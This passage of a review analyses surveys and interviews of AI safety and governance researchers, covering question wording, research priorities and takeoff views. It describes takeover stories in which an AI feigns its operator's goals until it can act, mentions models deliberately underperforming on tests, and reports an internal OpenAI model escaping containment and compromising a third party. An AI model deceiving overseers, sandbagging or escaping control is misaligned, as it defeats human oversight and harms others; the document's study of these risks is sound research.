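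His respondents' comments give some idea of how much the wording mattered. One answered 50% to the misalignment question but noted that it technically covered futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI and humanity misses out on the benefits. On a narrower reading, this person's answer was about 15%. Another answered 56%, assuming the question was about AI systems doing harm, but would have said 38% if taking it literally, because what the deployers want might itself be bad. A third answered 96%, counting disasters caused by deployers who didn't care what happened, and would have said 85% without them. The choice of reading changed these three people's answers by 35, 18 and 11 points, so it could easily produce a 17-point gap between two surveys if enough respondents were in the same position.

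A member of the August 2020 team thought the gap probably came from wording, chance and the influence of Bensinger's views and employer. That seems right, and MIRI's share can account for perhaps half the gap. The rest can't be divided among these causes because the people, the question and the answer format all changed at once.

### Experiments on wording

A surveyor can isolate the effect of wording by splitting one sample at random and giving each group a different version of the question. Any difference between the groups' answers is then due to the wording or to chance. The experiments described here surveyed the general public and AI researchers in general, so they can show how large framing effects can be, but not how large they are among safety and governance researchers.

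In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) estimated various risks to humanity. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

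In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample of graduates to complete the phrase "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

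The institute surveyed the same pool a second time rather than splitting it at random, but no ordinary change of opinion could explain such a drop. The cause is hard to identify because the institute changed both the answer format and the examples that came with it. People may treat percentages as a scale from 1 to 99 and find it hard to express a tiny risk. Or they may have seen several very unlikely events in the examples and judged extinction to be similarly unlikely. One reader suggested separating the two effects by repeating the test twice, once with the rare events written as percentages and once with odds but only everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

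An institute employee expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, since most experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that they could be less sensitive than the public and still be strongly affected, because the format changed the public's answers by a factor of almost a million. If experts' answers fell by a factor of a thousand, an estimate of 3% would become 0.003%.

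AI Impacts, whose respondents also answer in percentages, gave several reasons to think its results aren't distorted in this way. Someone who believes the risk is tiny and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are even harder to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. The effect has also appeared only once, and nobody knows whether answers in odds are more reliable than answers in percentages.

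The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% when they answered in percentages, and it still fell sharply when the institute asked for odds, which weakens the argument about whole numbers. AI Impacts's better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had thought little about it. If 5% were a mistake that people correct on reflection, the first group's answers should be lower. But people who find a risk alarming are also more likely to keep thinking about it, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

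AI Impacts has included randomized wording tests in its own survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes several from the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

| What the surveyors varied | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do better and more cheaply than people | Every task: 50% chance by 2047 | Every occupation: 50% chance by 2116 |
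| How people give dates for "every task" | Name the year for a given probability: 50% chance in 17 years | Name the probability for a given year: 50% chance in 34 years |
| How the extinction question describes the cause | "Future AI advances": 47% of people give at least a 10% chance | "Human inability to control" AI: 51% give at least a 10% chance |
| Examples of AI safety research | Four examples | The same four plus one about bias: no effect on how much priority people give such research |

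The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to explain logically. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what businesses adopt, and both exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks, but respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys placed it much later.

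The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people asked about occupations predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters, or whether respondents simply see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

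The comparison between asking for years and asking for probabilities is cleaner, because the event is the same in both versions. Some people estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the probability by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's answers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years. In the second group's answers, the chance was still below 50% after 20 years and didn't reach that level until year 34.

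This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts used both formats in both years, so the comparison is fair. If it had used one format in 2022 and the other in 2023, nobody could have distinguished a change in opinion from the effect of the format. A survey can therefore be a good guide to whether expectations are changing even if it is a poor guide to when something will happen.

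The extinction questions show the same puzzle as the two researcher surveys, on a smaller scale. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, yet answers to the question about losing control were four points higher than answers to the general one. Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The difference could also be chance, since 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 answered the one about control, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points.

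Yet the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the question about control. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. Here, the share answering 10% or more went from just under half to just over half, and the median doubled. The same could happen between two rounds of a survey of researchers, and a headline about "doubling" would then describe a change among only a few people in a hundred.

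### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Even if respondents all understand a question, the people who write up the results can describe it wrongly. This happened in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), the first report on a monthly survey of 339 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. The report put the average expert's view at "a 23% chance" of the world most closely matching a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, and 28% for the slow scenario.

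The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress to panelists and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a share of votes, which is different from a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

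A panelist's forecast depends on three beliefs. Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it if progress was not. The expected share of votes is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

This equals *p* only in special cases, for example if the panel is certain to be unanimous and correct. Three imaginary panelists who all forecast 23% could have very different views:

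| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not (*b*) | Panelist's own probability of rapid progress (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writing as titotal, pressed the institute on this. One had also objected that the earliest summaries left out the words "best matching". Respondents had to choose among three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" could mean only that the rapid scenario was the closest of the three. Even the slow scenario was demanding by the standards of 2025, with household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less than that still had to choose "slow".

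The institute asked about votes because it wants to score its panelists' accuracy. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario has come true, and there will be no official figure to check, so the panel's own vote provides one. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that such a question is useful with stubborn respondents, because a person who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make an informative forecast of what everyone else will say.

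By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. According to the corrected announcement, the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. A copy of the earlier report on another website still has the old sentence.

We can't tell from the correction what respondents had in mind. The scenario descriptions took up more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted giving his own probability instead of a forecast of votes. If others did the same, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions. Titotal suggested asking people first for their own probabilities and then for a forecast of the vote, which the institute could still score.

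This was one question out of 18, and Karger noted that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. The error has little effect on questions with a measurable answer, such as how much electricity AI will use. It matters more to anyone who wants to use the 23% as a baseline for tracking how experts' expectations of rapid progress change. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first round for the first time, but it chose a different one, about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

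## Surveys on goals, research priorities and the value of interventions

Bensinger's survey and the one by Clarke and colleagues covered what might go wrong with AI, but not what people should do about it. A reader of the August 2020 survey complained that experts could all give humanity a 10% chance of handling AI well and still disagree about whether to shut down AI research or fund more of it. One of the authors agreed, and replied that Clarke and colleagues had only wanted to know what respondents thought the cause would be if something went wrong.

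Researchers also need beliefs about an action's effects, and about what would have to be given up for it, before they can recommend it. Two researchers who expect a catastrophe can disagree about a safety test because one thinks it would reveal dangers and the other thinks it would create a false sense of security.

### Disagreement over whether an action helps or harms

Disagreement about whether an action helps or harms is more serious than disagreement about how much it helps, because one funder's grant may undo another's. A survey can reveal this disagreement only if its answer options separate "harmful" from "useless" and its published results include more than averages. Suppose ten researchers rate a project from −2 (very harmful) to 2 (very helpful). The mean is 0 if all ten are indifferent and answer 0, but it is also 0 if five answer −2 and five answer 2, in which case half the group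 would want to stop the project. A scale from "low priority" to "high priority" would hide this opposition, because the five opponents would have to choose "low", the same answer as anyone who thought the project was just a waste of money.

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that also advances AI capabilities. Eleven replied, and their views differed. One thought such work mainly hastened the destruction of everything. Another thought the considerations on each side were of similar size, because if AGI comes sooner, there is less time for safety research, but fewer developers will be building it at the critical moment. A third saw a lot of value in having people who worry about the risks throughout AI companies, and thought the line between safety and capabilities was often too blurry to guide decisions.

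Several answers depended on details that a rating scale would have missed. The respondent who feared the destruction of everything would accept some capabilities research if a careful team kept it strictly private. Another thought that publishing work on the main obstacles to AGI was probably harmful, but that most academic machine learning mattered much less. If a survey had asked only whether "capabilities work" was good or bad, these people would have been rating different things. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew had a range of views, so the replies show why researchers disagree but not how many hold each view.

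### Rethink Priorities' survey of governance goals

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, and 107 responded (47%). Open Philanthropy commissioned the project. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) explain in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that uncertainty about strategy was holding the field back.

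The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals". An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities gave the example, from global health, of developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

Respondents also described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI and achieve lasting good outcomes. The other questions covered goals missing from the list, the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and when respondents expected transformative AI.

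The public post contains no results. Rethink Priorities first gave a summary to people who requested access, and expected them to follow a policy on sharing the information. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because one of the authors had changed his mind about the risks and benefits, and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users. The sharing policy still applies, so people in the field can use the findings but can't freely argue about them in public, which makes mistakes harder to catch.

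The results may also have influenced the field they describe. The same author knew of two training programmes that had put the report on their reading lists. If newcomers learn which goals senior researchers favour and then give similar answers in a later survey, the agreement will wrongly look like independent support.

He also regretted that the survey came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. He thought ChatGPT and later events had greatly changed what governance work there was to do, for example by making governments more open to new policies, and that readers might notice "some odd omissions". He still considered the report a good overview for people who already knew the basics, and said the team might run a follow-up in a year or two.

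In a follow-up, the list of 53 goals would be out of date. Surveys about probabilities mostly avoid this problem, because it still makes sense to ask about the chance of catastrophe after a product launch. Keeping the old list would leave out goals that have become important since, while revising it would limit comparisons to the goals on both lists. Respondents may react differently even to those goals, because governments have already achieved some of them.

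### Fifty safety practices with almost no opposition

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and 51 of the 92 experts invited (55%) responded. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the Centre published the average rating for every statement. "AGI labs" meant companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

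Respondents agreed with nearly all the statements. On average, 85% agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed, and the mean rating was 1.39. All but one of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it, test it for dangerous capabilities, and commission both third-party audits and external "red teams" that look for ways to make it misbehave. Risk assessment would easily count as a consensus under the rule that Saeri and colleagues used in 2026, because its mean of 1.9 is possible only if at least 85% of those with an opinion strongly agreed.

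The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones drew the most disagreement, at 16% (six of 37 people). Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model was the only practice without majority support, with 42% agreeing, 13% disagreeing and the rest neutral or unsure.

Many of the statements are hard to reject because they use vague terms, such as "appropriate" safety restrictions, "adequate" measures against espionage, and a pause in development if a lab detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone who wanted a pause in 2023 and someone who expected no model to be that dangerous for decades could both strongly agree with the last of these. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and note that some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI. They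 still call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can turn widely supported principles into detailed rules.

The choice of statements probably raised agreement too. All 50 recommend some form of precaution or openness, and none recommends, for instance, releasing models earlier to give society time to adapt. None includes what a practice would cost or what a lab would have to give up for it. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are given, which the surveyors could have measured by giving half the sample opposite versions of a few statements.

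Still, wording can't explain all of the agreement. Commissioning an external audit before each major release is fairly concrete and takes time and money, yet its mean rating was 1.8. Respondents were also endorsing more than the industry had promised. OpenAI had announced plans for such audits at the time, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

Support was lower for particular methods than for the principles behind them. "Appropriate" safety restrictions averaged 1.8, but deploying models in stages averaged 1.3. Offering powerful models only through an interface that the lab controls averaged 1.2, even though the statement was only that labs should "strongly consider" it. Schuett and colleagues think these statements may have been too general, because the best way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Enterprise risk management,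 a formal system for handling risk across an organisation, averaged only 1.0, but a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know", probably because they had never heard of it.

The results also depend on who took part. Schuett and colleagues chose experts partly by reputation and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AGI labs, and 11 of the 33 who agreed to be named listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Lab staff were also the most supportive, with a mean of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

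The paper reports these differences as highly significant, but the test overstates their certainty. Its statistic, U, counts the pairs (one member from each group) in which the first group's value is higher. With 25 people from labs and 13 from academia, U could be at most 325, but the reported value is 325,295. Schuett and colleagues must have compared individual ratings, which treats one person's 50 answers as if they came from 50 people. No single practice showed a significant difference between sectors.

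So agreement was high partly because people in the field wanted outside checks on AI companies, and partly because the statements left out the contentious details. Some of those details came up when 21 of the invited experts met for a workshop while the survey was open. They said the obstacles to establishing best practices included different views on when AGI would arrive, the incentive to race, and the lack of agreed criteria for judging an audit.

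### Ranking 105 areas of technical research

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) tried to rank technical research by how much an extra grant would achieve, which is more useful to a funder with limited money than a list on which almost everything scores well. It divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them (10%) responded.

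Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about the areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two mean ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Monitoring of AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7.

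| Rank | Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
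| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
| 73 | Model robustness and "oracle protection" | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
| 74 | Double descent (a puzzle about why oversized models work well) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
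| 76 | Analysis of optimization and "loss landscapes" | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Respondents rated practical testing and monitoring well above the mathematical theory of machine learning. Six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. The people who rated the bottom three areas gave them low marks for importance, even though they had chosen the category containing them as one they knew. Respondents might promote their own specialities, especially in a survey written for funders, and O'Brien and colleagues asked everyone to rate areas they knew partly so that any such bias would be similar across areas.

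The exact rankings mean very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its mean importance would have fallen to 4.33 and its score to 18.4 (4.33 × 4.25), putting it sixth. Different people also rated different areas, so specialists who rate generously could place their area above one that stricter raters considered equally useful.

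Another 29 areas have no rank because two or fewer people rated them for importance or tractability, so the missing ranks are not evidence of low priority. They include all the areas listed under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Methods for mitigating the concentration of power are among the unranked areas, although people polled at a 2026 meeting on existential risk wanted much more work on AI-enabled human takeover. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research are also unranked, although such automation is central to the usual argument for a fast takeoff.

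The scoring formula also favours problems that a modest grant can help with. Access control, which limits who can use a system and how, tied for third in importance with a mean of 4.75, but its tractability of 2.75 put it 44th overall. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control ranked 58th, with 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and suggest they need larger, multi-year programmes. The main ranking is therefore a poor guide for a government with $1 billion to spend.

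O'Brien and colleagues measured how far the raters agreed by calculating the variance, which is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. The variance would be about 2 if all five answers were equally common. One of the areas the raters agreed on most was finding hidden abilities in models, including cases where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sixteen people rated this area's tractability, with a mean of 4.25 and a variance of 0.20, so 12 must have chosen "agree" and four "strongly agree".

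At the other extreme, 12 people rated the tractability of building AI systems whose safety others can verify. The mean was a middling 3.33, but the variance was 2.97, higher than if the answers had been spread evenly over the scale. Some must have thought that $10 million would bring real progress and others that it would bring almost none. Researchers were also divided over the security of data centres and over "circuit analysis", which tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing its internal workings. A funder who looked only at the averages would mistake this disagreement for a consensus that these areas are mediocre.

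The rating scale couldn't distinguish respondents who thought research was harmful from those who thought it was ineffective. Anyone who thought an area of research harmful on balance could only "strongly disagree" that it would reduce risk, which is also the natural answer for someone who thinks it would do nothing. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might cancel out its benefits by also speeding up AI development.

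### Putting a value on the work

The August 2020 survey collected estimates of the overall risk with and without further work by the community, and the difference between them indicates the estimated value of that work as a whole. The median was 10% with the work and 25% without it, and the mean was 23% with it and 32% without it.

The difference between the medians, 15 points or 60% of the total risk, isn't necessarily the reduction that the typical respondent expected from the work. Suppose five people estimate the risk without the work at 25%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 30%. If the first thinks the work reduces it to 5% and the other four think it makes no difference, the median still falls from 25% to 10%.

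Means don't have this problem. If the same people answered both questions, the difference between the means is the average reduction they expected: 9 percentage points, or 28% of the risk they expected without the work. That is still a lot for a community of a few hundred people. But it is the value of all the community's future work, and a donor needs to know the value of the next grant. If that work came to 30,000 person-years, for example, the average person-year would lower the risk by three in a million. The next person-year could lower it by much more or much less, depending on how it was spent.

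On this pair of questions, a respondent who thought the community was doing harm would have given a lower risk for the world without its work. The published averages don't show whether anyone did.

For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value various goods relative to one additional technical alignment researcher, defined as an average graduate of a training programme like MATS. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, and most of the rest had failed a comprehension check. The median respondent thought that $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

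With this method, respondents can't rate everything highly, as they could in the survey of safety practices, but they have to know exactly what they are trading. They valued a five-point improvement in US AI policy at about $8 million, which one commenter found far too low for a government that can make binding rules for all the leading labs. Another thought that "5%" was badly defined, and that a government with almost no competence on AI could easily become 5% more competent. The survey had defined it as moving the expected policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes. The commenter found this clearer but still leaned towards the alternative at the same price, 32.5 good video explainers. Alexander recommended using the results only as "a very rough starting point".

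### Polling and reasoning back from the end goal

Some people doubt that surveys are useful for choosing goals. They would start from the desired end, such as avoiding a takeover by AI, ask what would have to happen just before it and what stands in the way, and repeat these questions until they reached something a person could start on now. A poll mostly collects ratings of goals that someone has already thought of, often from people who haven't reasoned this way about most of them, so the averages often reflect first impressions rather than analysis.

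Rethink Priorities had more modest aims for its survey, including to "broaden the range of options people can easily consider". One reader who was exploring AI governance wrote that the list had shown them how much there was to do. The 2023 survey of safety practices provides better evidence that polls can widen the options. Its 50 statements came from company practice, published proposals and talks with experts, and respondents suggested another 50. Some were variations on the originals, but others were new, such as protecting whistleblowers, tracking how well models can automate AI research, and keeping open a way to stop short of building AGI. Almost none of the suggestions came from more than one person.

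These ideas came from an open question, though, not from the ratings. So the objection applies to treating average ratings as a plan, and much less to asking people what is missing.

Reasoning back from the end also has a weakness, because the result depends on the plan a person starts with. Someone who hopes for an international agreement to slow AI development might want governments to be able to inspect every developer's largest projects, while someone who hopes that one careful developer will stay ahead might want that developer to keep its projects secret. Both could reason correctly and still arrive at goals that undermine each other. Rethink Priorities asked the same people about their theories of victory and their reactions to 53 goals, so it could check whether those who disagreed about a goal also had different plans, or shared a plan but disagreed about whether the goal would serve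 it.

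## Interviews on takeoff, threats and strategy

An interviewer can ask people why they favour a goal, and can notice when two of them have understood a question differently. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked safety researchers about "human-level AI", which he defined as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Interviewees often objected to this definition, offered one they preferred and answered using that. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind thought the bar was far too high, since no human can do anywhere near all of that work. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety non-profit Redwood Research preferred to discuss AI that makes AI research 15 or 20 times faster. Ben Cottier, who studies trends in AI, asked whether the "date" of human-level AI meant the year someone first builds it, the year it comes into wide use or the year it transforms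 society. On a questionnaire, all three might have just entered a year, and the surveyors would have averaged answers to different questions.

### Seventeen conversations

McLean held 17 interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, nine of them in the final month. They were semi-structured, so he worked from a standard list of questions but could rephrase them and follow up. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like and when it would arrive, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and how likely that was. He then asked people to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. He ended by asking about the most useful research and the community's mistakes.

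McLean chose interviewees for their seniority and their variety of opinions and backgrounds, but also for how easily he could reach them. He lists five who worked at AI companies (three at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic). Others included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, and Holly Elmore, who ran the US branch of the campaign group Pause AI. Two worked at FAR AI, the non-profit that funded the project. All 17 were at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk.

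| View | Held it | Rejected it | No position reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble a scaled-up language model | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| A "hard takeoff" is likely | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Misaligned AI takeover is a plausible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| AI development should slow down | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a good idea | 1 | 3 | 13 |

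Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted the takeover story, but eight others have no reported position on it, as the last column shows. McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, and he warns readers not to count these people as opponents. If all eight accepted the story too, the total would be 15, so the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 88%. For a hard takeoff, the range is 24% to 94%. If a later questionnaire found that 70% of researchers accepted the takeover story, comparing that with "41% in 2024" could suggest a rise even if views hadn't changed.

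The two rows on slowing down show that support depended heavily on the exact proposal. Supporters outnumbered opponents three to one on slowing AI development in some way, but the ratio was reversed for campaigning for a pause. Turner would have preferred a slower natural pace, but in February 2024 he saw the pause proposals as a panicked response to theories of danger he considered baseless.

### Would language models be enough?

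The seven who expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, such as GPT-4, still thought it would need changes to its design and training, and extra software to help it make and carry out plans. Two of them also argued that researchers should prepare for danger from the existing kind of model even if another kind is more likely, because they can study existing models but not unknown future ones.

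The four doubters had various reasons. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said in September 2023 that developers might run out of training data before AI reached human level. In February 2024 Daniel Filan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, recalled that many people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the exciting breakthrough at the time. He suspected people were making the same mistake with language models.

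A related question was whether skill at short tasks would carry over to long ones. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, said in February 2024 that models could solve a five-minute maths puzzle but were nowhere near writing a maths textbook. That gap has since narrowed a lot. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone has doubled about every six months since 2019, and that it is now hard to assemble enough test tasks that would take a person several days. Developers made this progress by extending language models, which supports the seven's view.

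### How a catastrophe might happen

In the usual takeover story, someone builds a capable AI agent whose goals differ slightly from its operator's. The agent works out that it could achieve almost any goal more easily if it controlled the world, and it may pretend to share its operator's goals until it can act. To answer the objection that software can't conquer anything by itself, Gleave asked people to imagine a thousand copies of themselves working without rest, more people than most university departments have.

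Turner was one of the two who rejected the story. Older arguments had often assumed that an AI would take instructions too literally, but by February 2024 people could describe a short program to a language model in a few words and usually get what they wanted. He still thought an AI could take over if a human told it to, so a questionnaire item about "AI takeover" would not have distinguished him from people who fear the AI's own goals.

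An incident in July 2026 complicated his point. An OpenAI model that the company used only internally broke out of its containment environment and compromised a third party's systems. Field reports that OpenAI had not anticipated this. So a model that understands instructions well can still do serious things nobody wanted, though the incident doesn't show that the model had the long-term aims that the takeover story requires.

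Other interviewees worried more about structural risks, which come from changes in society rather than from one AI system's plan. Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% in February 2024, and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Most people can now earn something by working, which limits how poor they can become, and she feared that AI would remove that limit. Filan imagined an economy run entirely by AI systems, with humans confined to a kind of wildlife preserve in Australia. Hadfield feared a collapse of trust. If banks and courts depend on AI systems that don't reliably follow social and legal rules, people may withdraw from those institutions, as in a bank run, and the economy may never recover.

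Hadfield's scenario doesn't fit any of the five that Clarke and colleagues described in 2020, so she would have had to put it under "other". Another four people leaned strongly towards the view that any catastrophe would involve a chain of events too complicated for a simple story. McLean often had to press people for a concrete example, so some of these scenarios are probably illustrations rather than firm predictions.

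### Remedies and regrets

When asked how the community might have prevented a catastrophe, eight people mentioned technical solutions, seven regulation, six a stronger safety culture among AI developers, and four a better basic understanding of AI. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model functions from its internal structure, with six people in favour and two against. Black-box evaluations, which test a model only by its behaviour, had four supporters, as did governance research.

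The interviews also show that to agree on a ranking, people would have to agree on how much certainty is necessary and how soon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered interpretability essential because he thought no other method could reliably rule out a model that deceives its developers. Cotra thought behavioural tests could provide perhaps 85% of what was needed. She thought interpretability might provide all of it after major breakthroughs, but doubted there was time to wait for them. These views date from early 2024, and the specialists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed a year later were still divided over one branch of interpretability.

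McLean also asked whether the research could backfire, usually by speeding up AI development. Many people objected to the question, saying that almost any useful safety research could do that. Cotra compared developers to people driving through fog toward a cliff, in a landscape that also has piles of gold. She would clear the fog, even though the drivers would then go faster.

On past mistakes, nine people thought the community had relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That may be partly why so many respondents in 2020 remembered losing confidence in the "Superintelligence" scenario. Eight found the community too insular, for example in dismissing AI ethics or neglecting academic journals. Six criticised its public messaging. Five thought it had probably done harm by helping to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Four thought too many members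 deferred to a few leaders, and three regretted its past neglect of policy and the public.

The named remarks don't seem to divide neatly into the two camps that one reader suspected were complaining about each other. One camp would want the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and the other would want it to be more independent of AI companies and more involved in policy. Gleave's views overlapped with both. He disliked long abstract arguments and wanted better relations with AI ethics, but he also wanted more researchers who were independent of corporate interests.

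### The missing pessimists

McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. He considers this a serious gap because many interviewees criticised MIRI. Hubinger did defend its theoretical research, arguing that nobody had capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did most of it.

The interviews were meant to map the range of opinion, and the absence of MIRI researchers is a large loss for that purpose. MIRI staff had been far more pessimistic than Bensinger's other respondents, and no one from MIRI was interviewed to explain why. Readers also get a one-sided account of whether the old theoretical arguments failed. Adding one or two MIRI researchers would barely change the counts, though, and a fair sample could easily have had none. If MIRI's share had been the same as in the August 2020 survey or Bensinger's, a group of 17 would have included between zero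 and three.

Another critic thought the sample overrepresented technical researchers and people at AI companies, Open Philanthropy and the groups it funds, all of whom the critic considered relatively optimistic.

### Reasons for and against a fast takeoff

McLean used "hard takeoff" to mean a jump to superintelligence within months, days or even hours of AI learning to do AI research. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor then at Cambridge, argued in February 2024 that human attention was holding research back. He said people make only a few decisions a day, and researchers who could think a million times faster would find much better designs just by thinking. He found it highly plausible that the world would go from life much as usual to out-of-control superhuman systems in less than a month. He thought this could result from a feedback loop in AI research or from an international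 crisis in which governments abandoned safeguards. In January 2024, Cotra expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years.

McLean did not ask the one interviewee who doubted a hard takeoff to explain why. When a reader raised this, he guessed that such doubters expect AI to transform the world before it starts improving itself. If so, the two sides could agree that the self-improvement feedback loop is real and disagree only about whether it starts before or after AI transforms the world.

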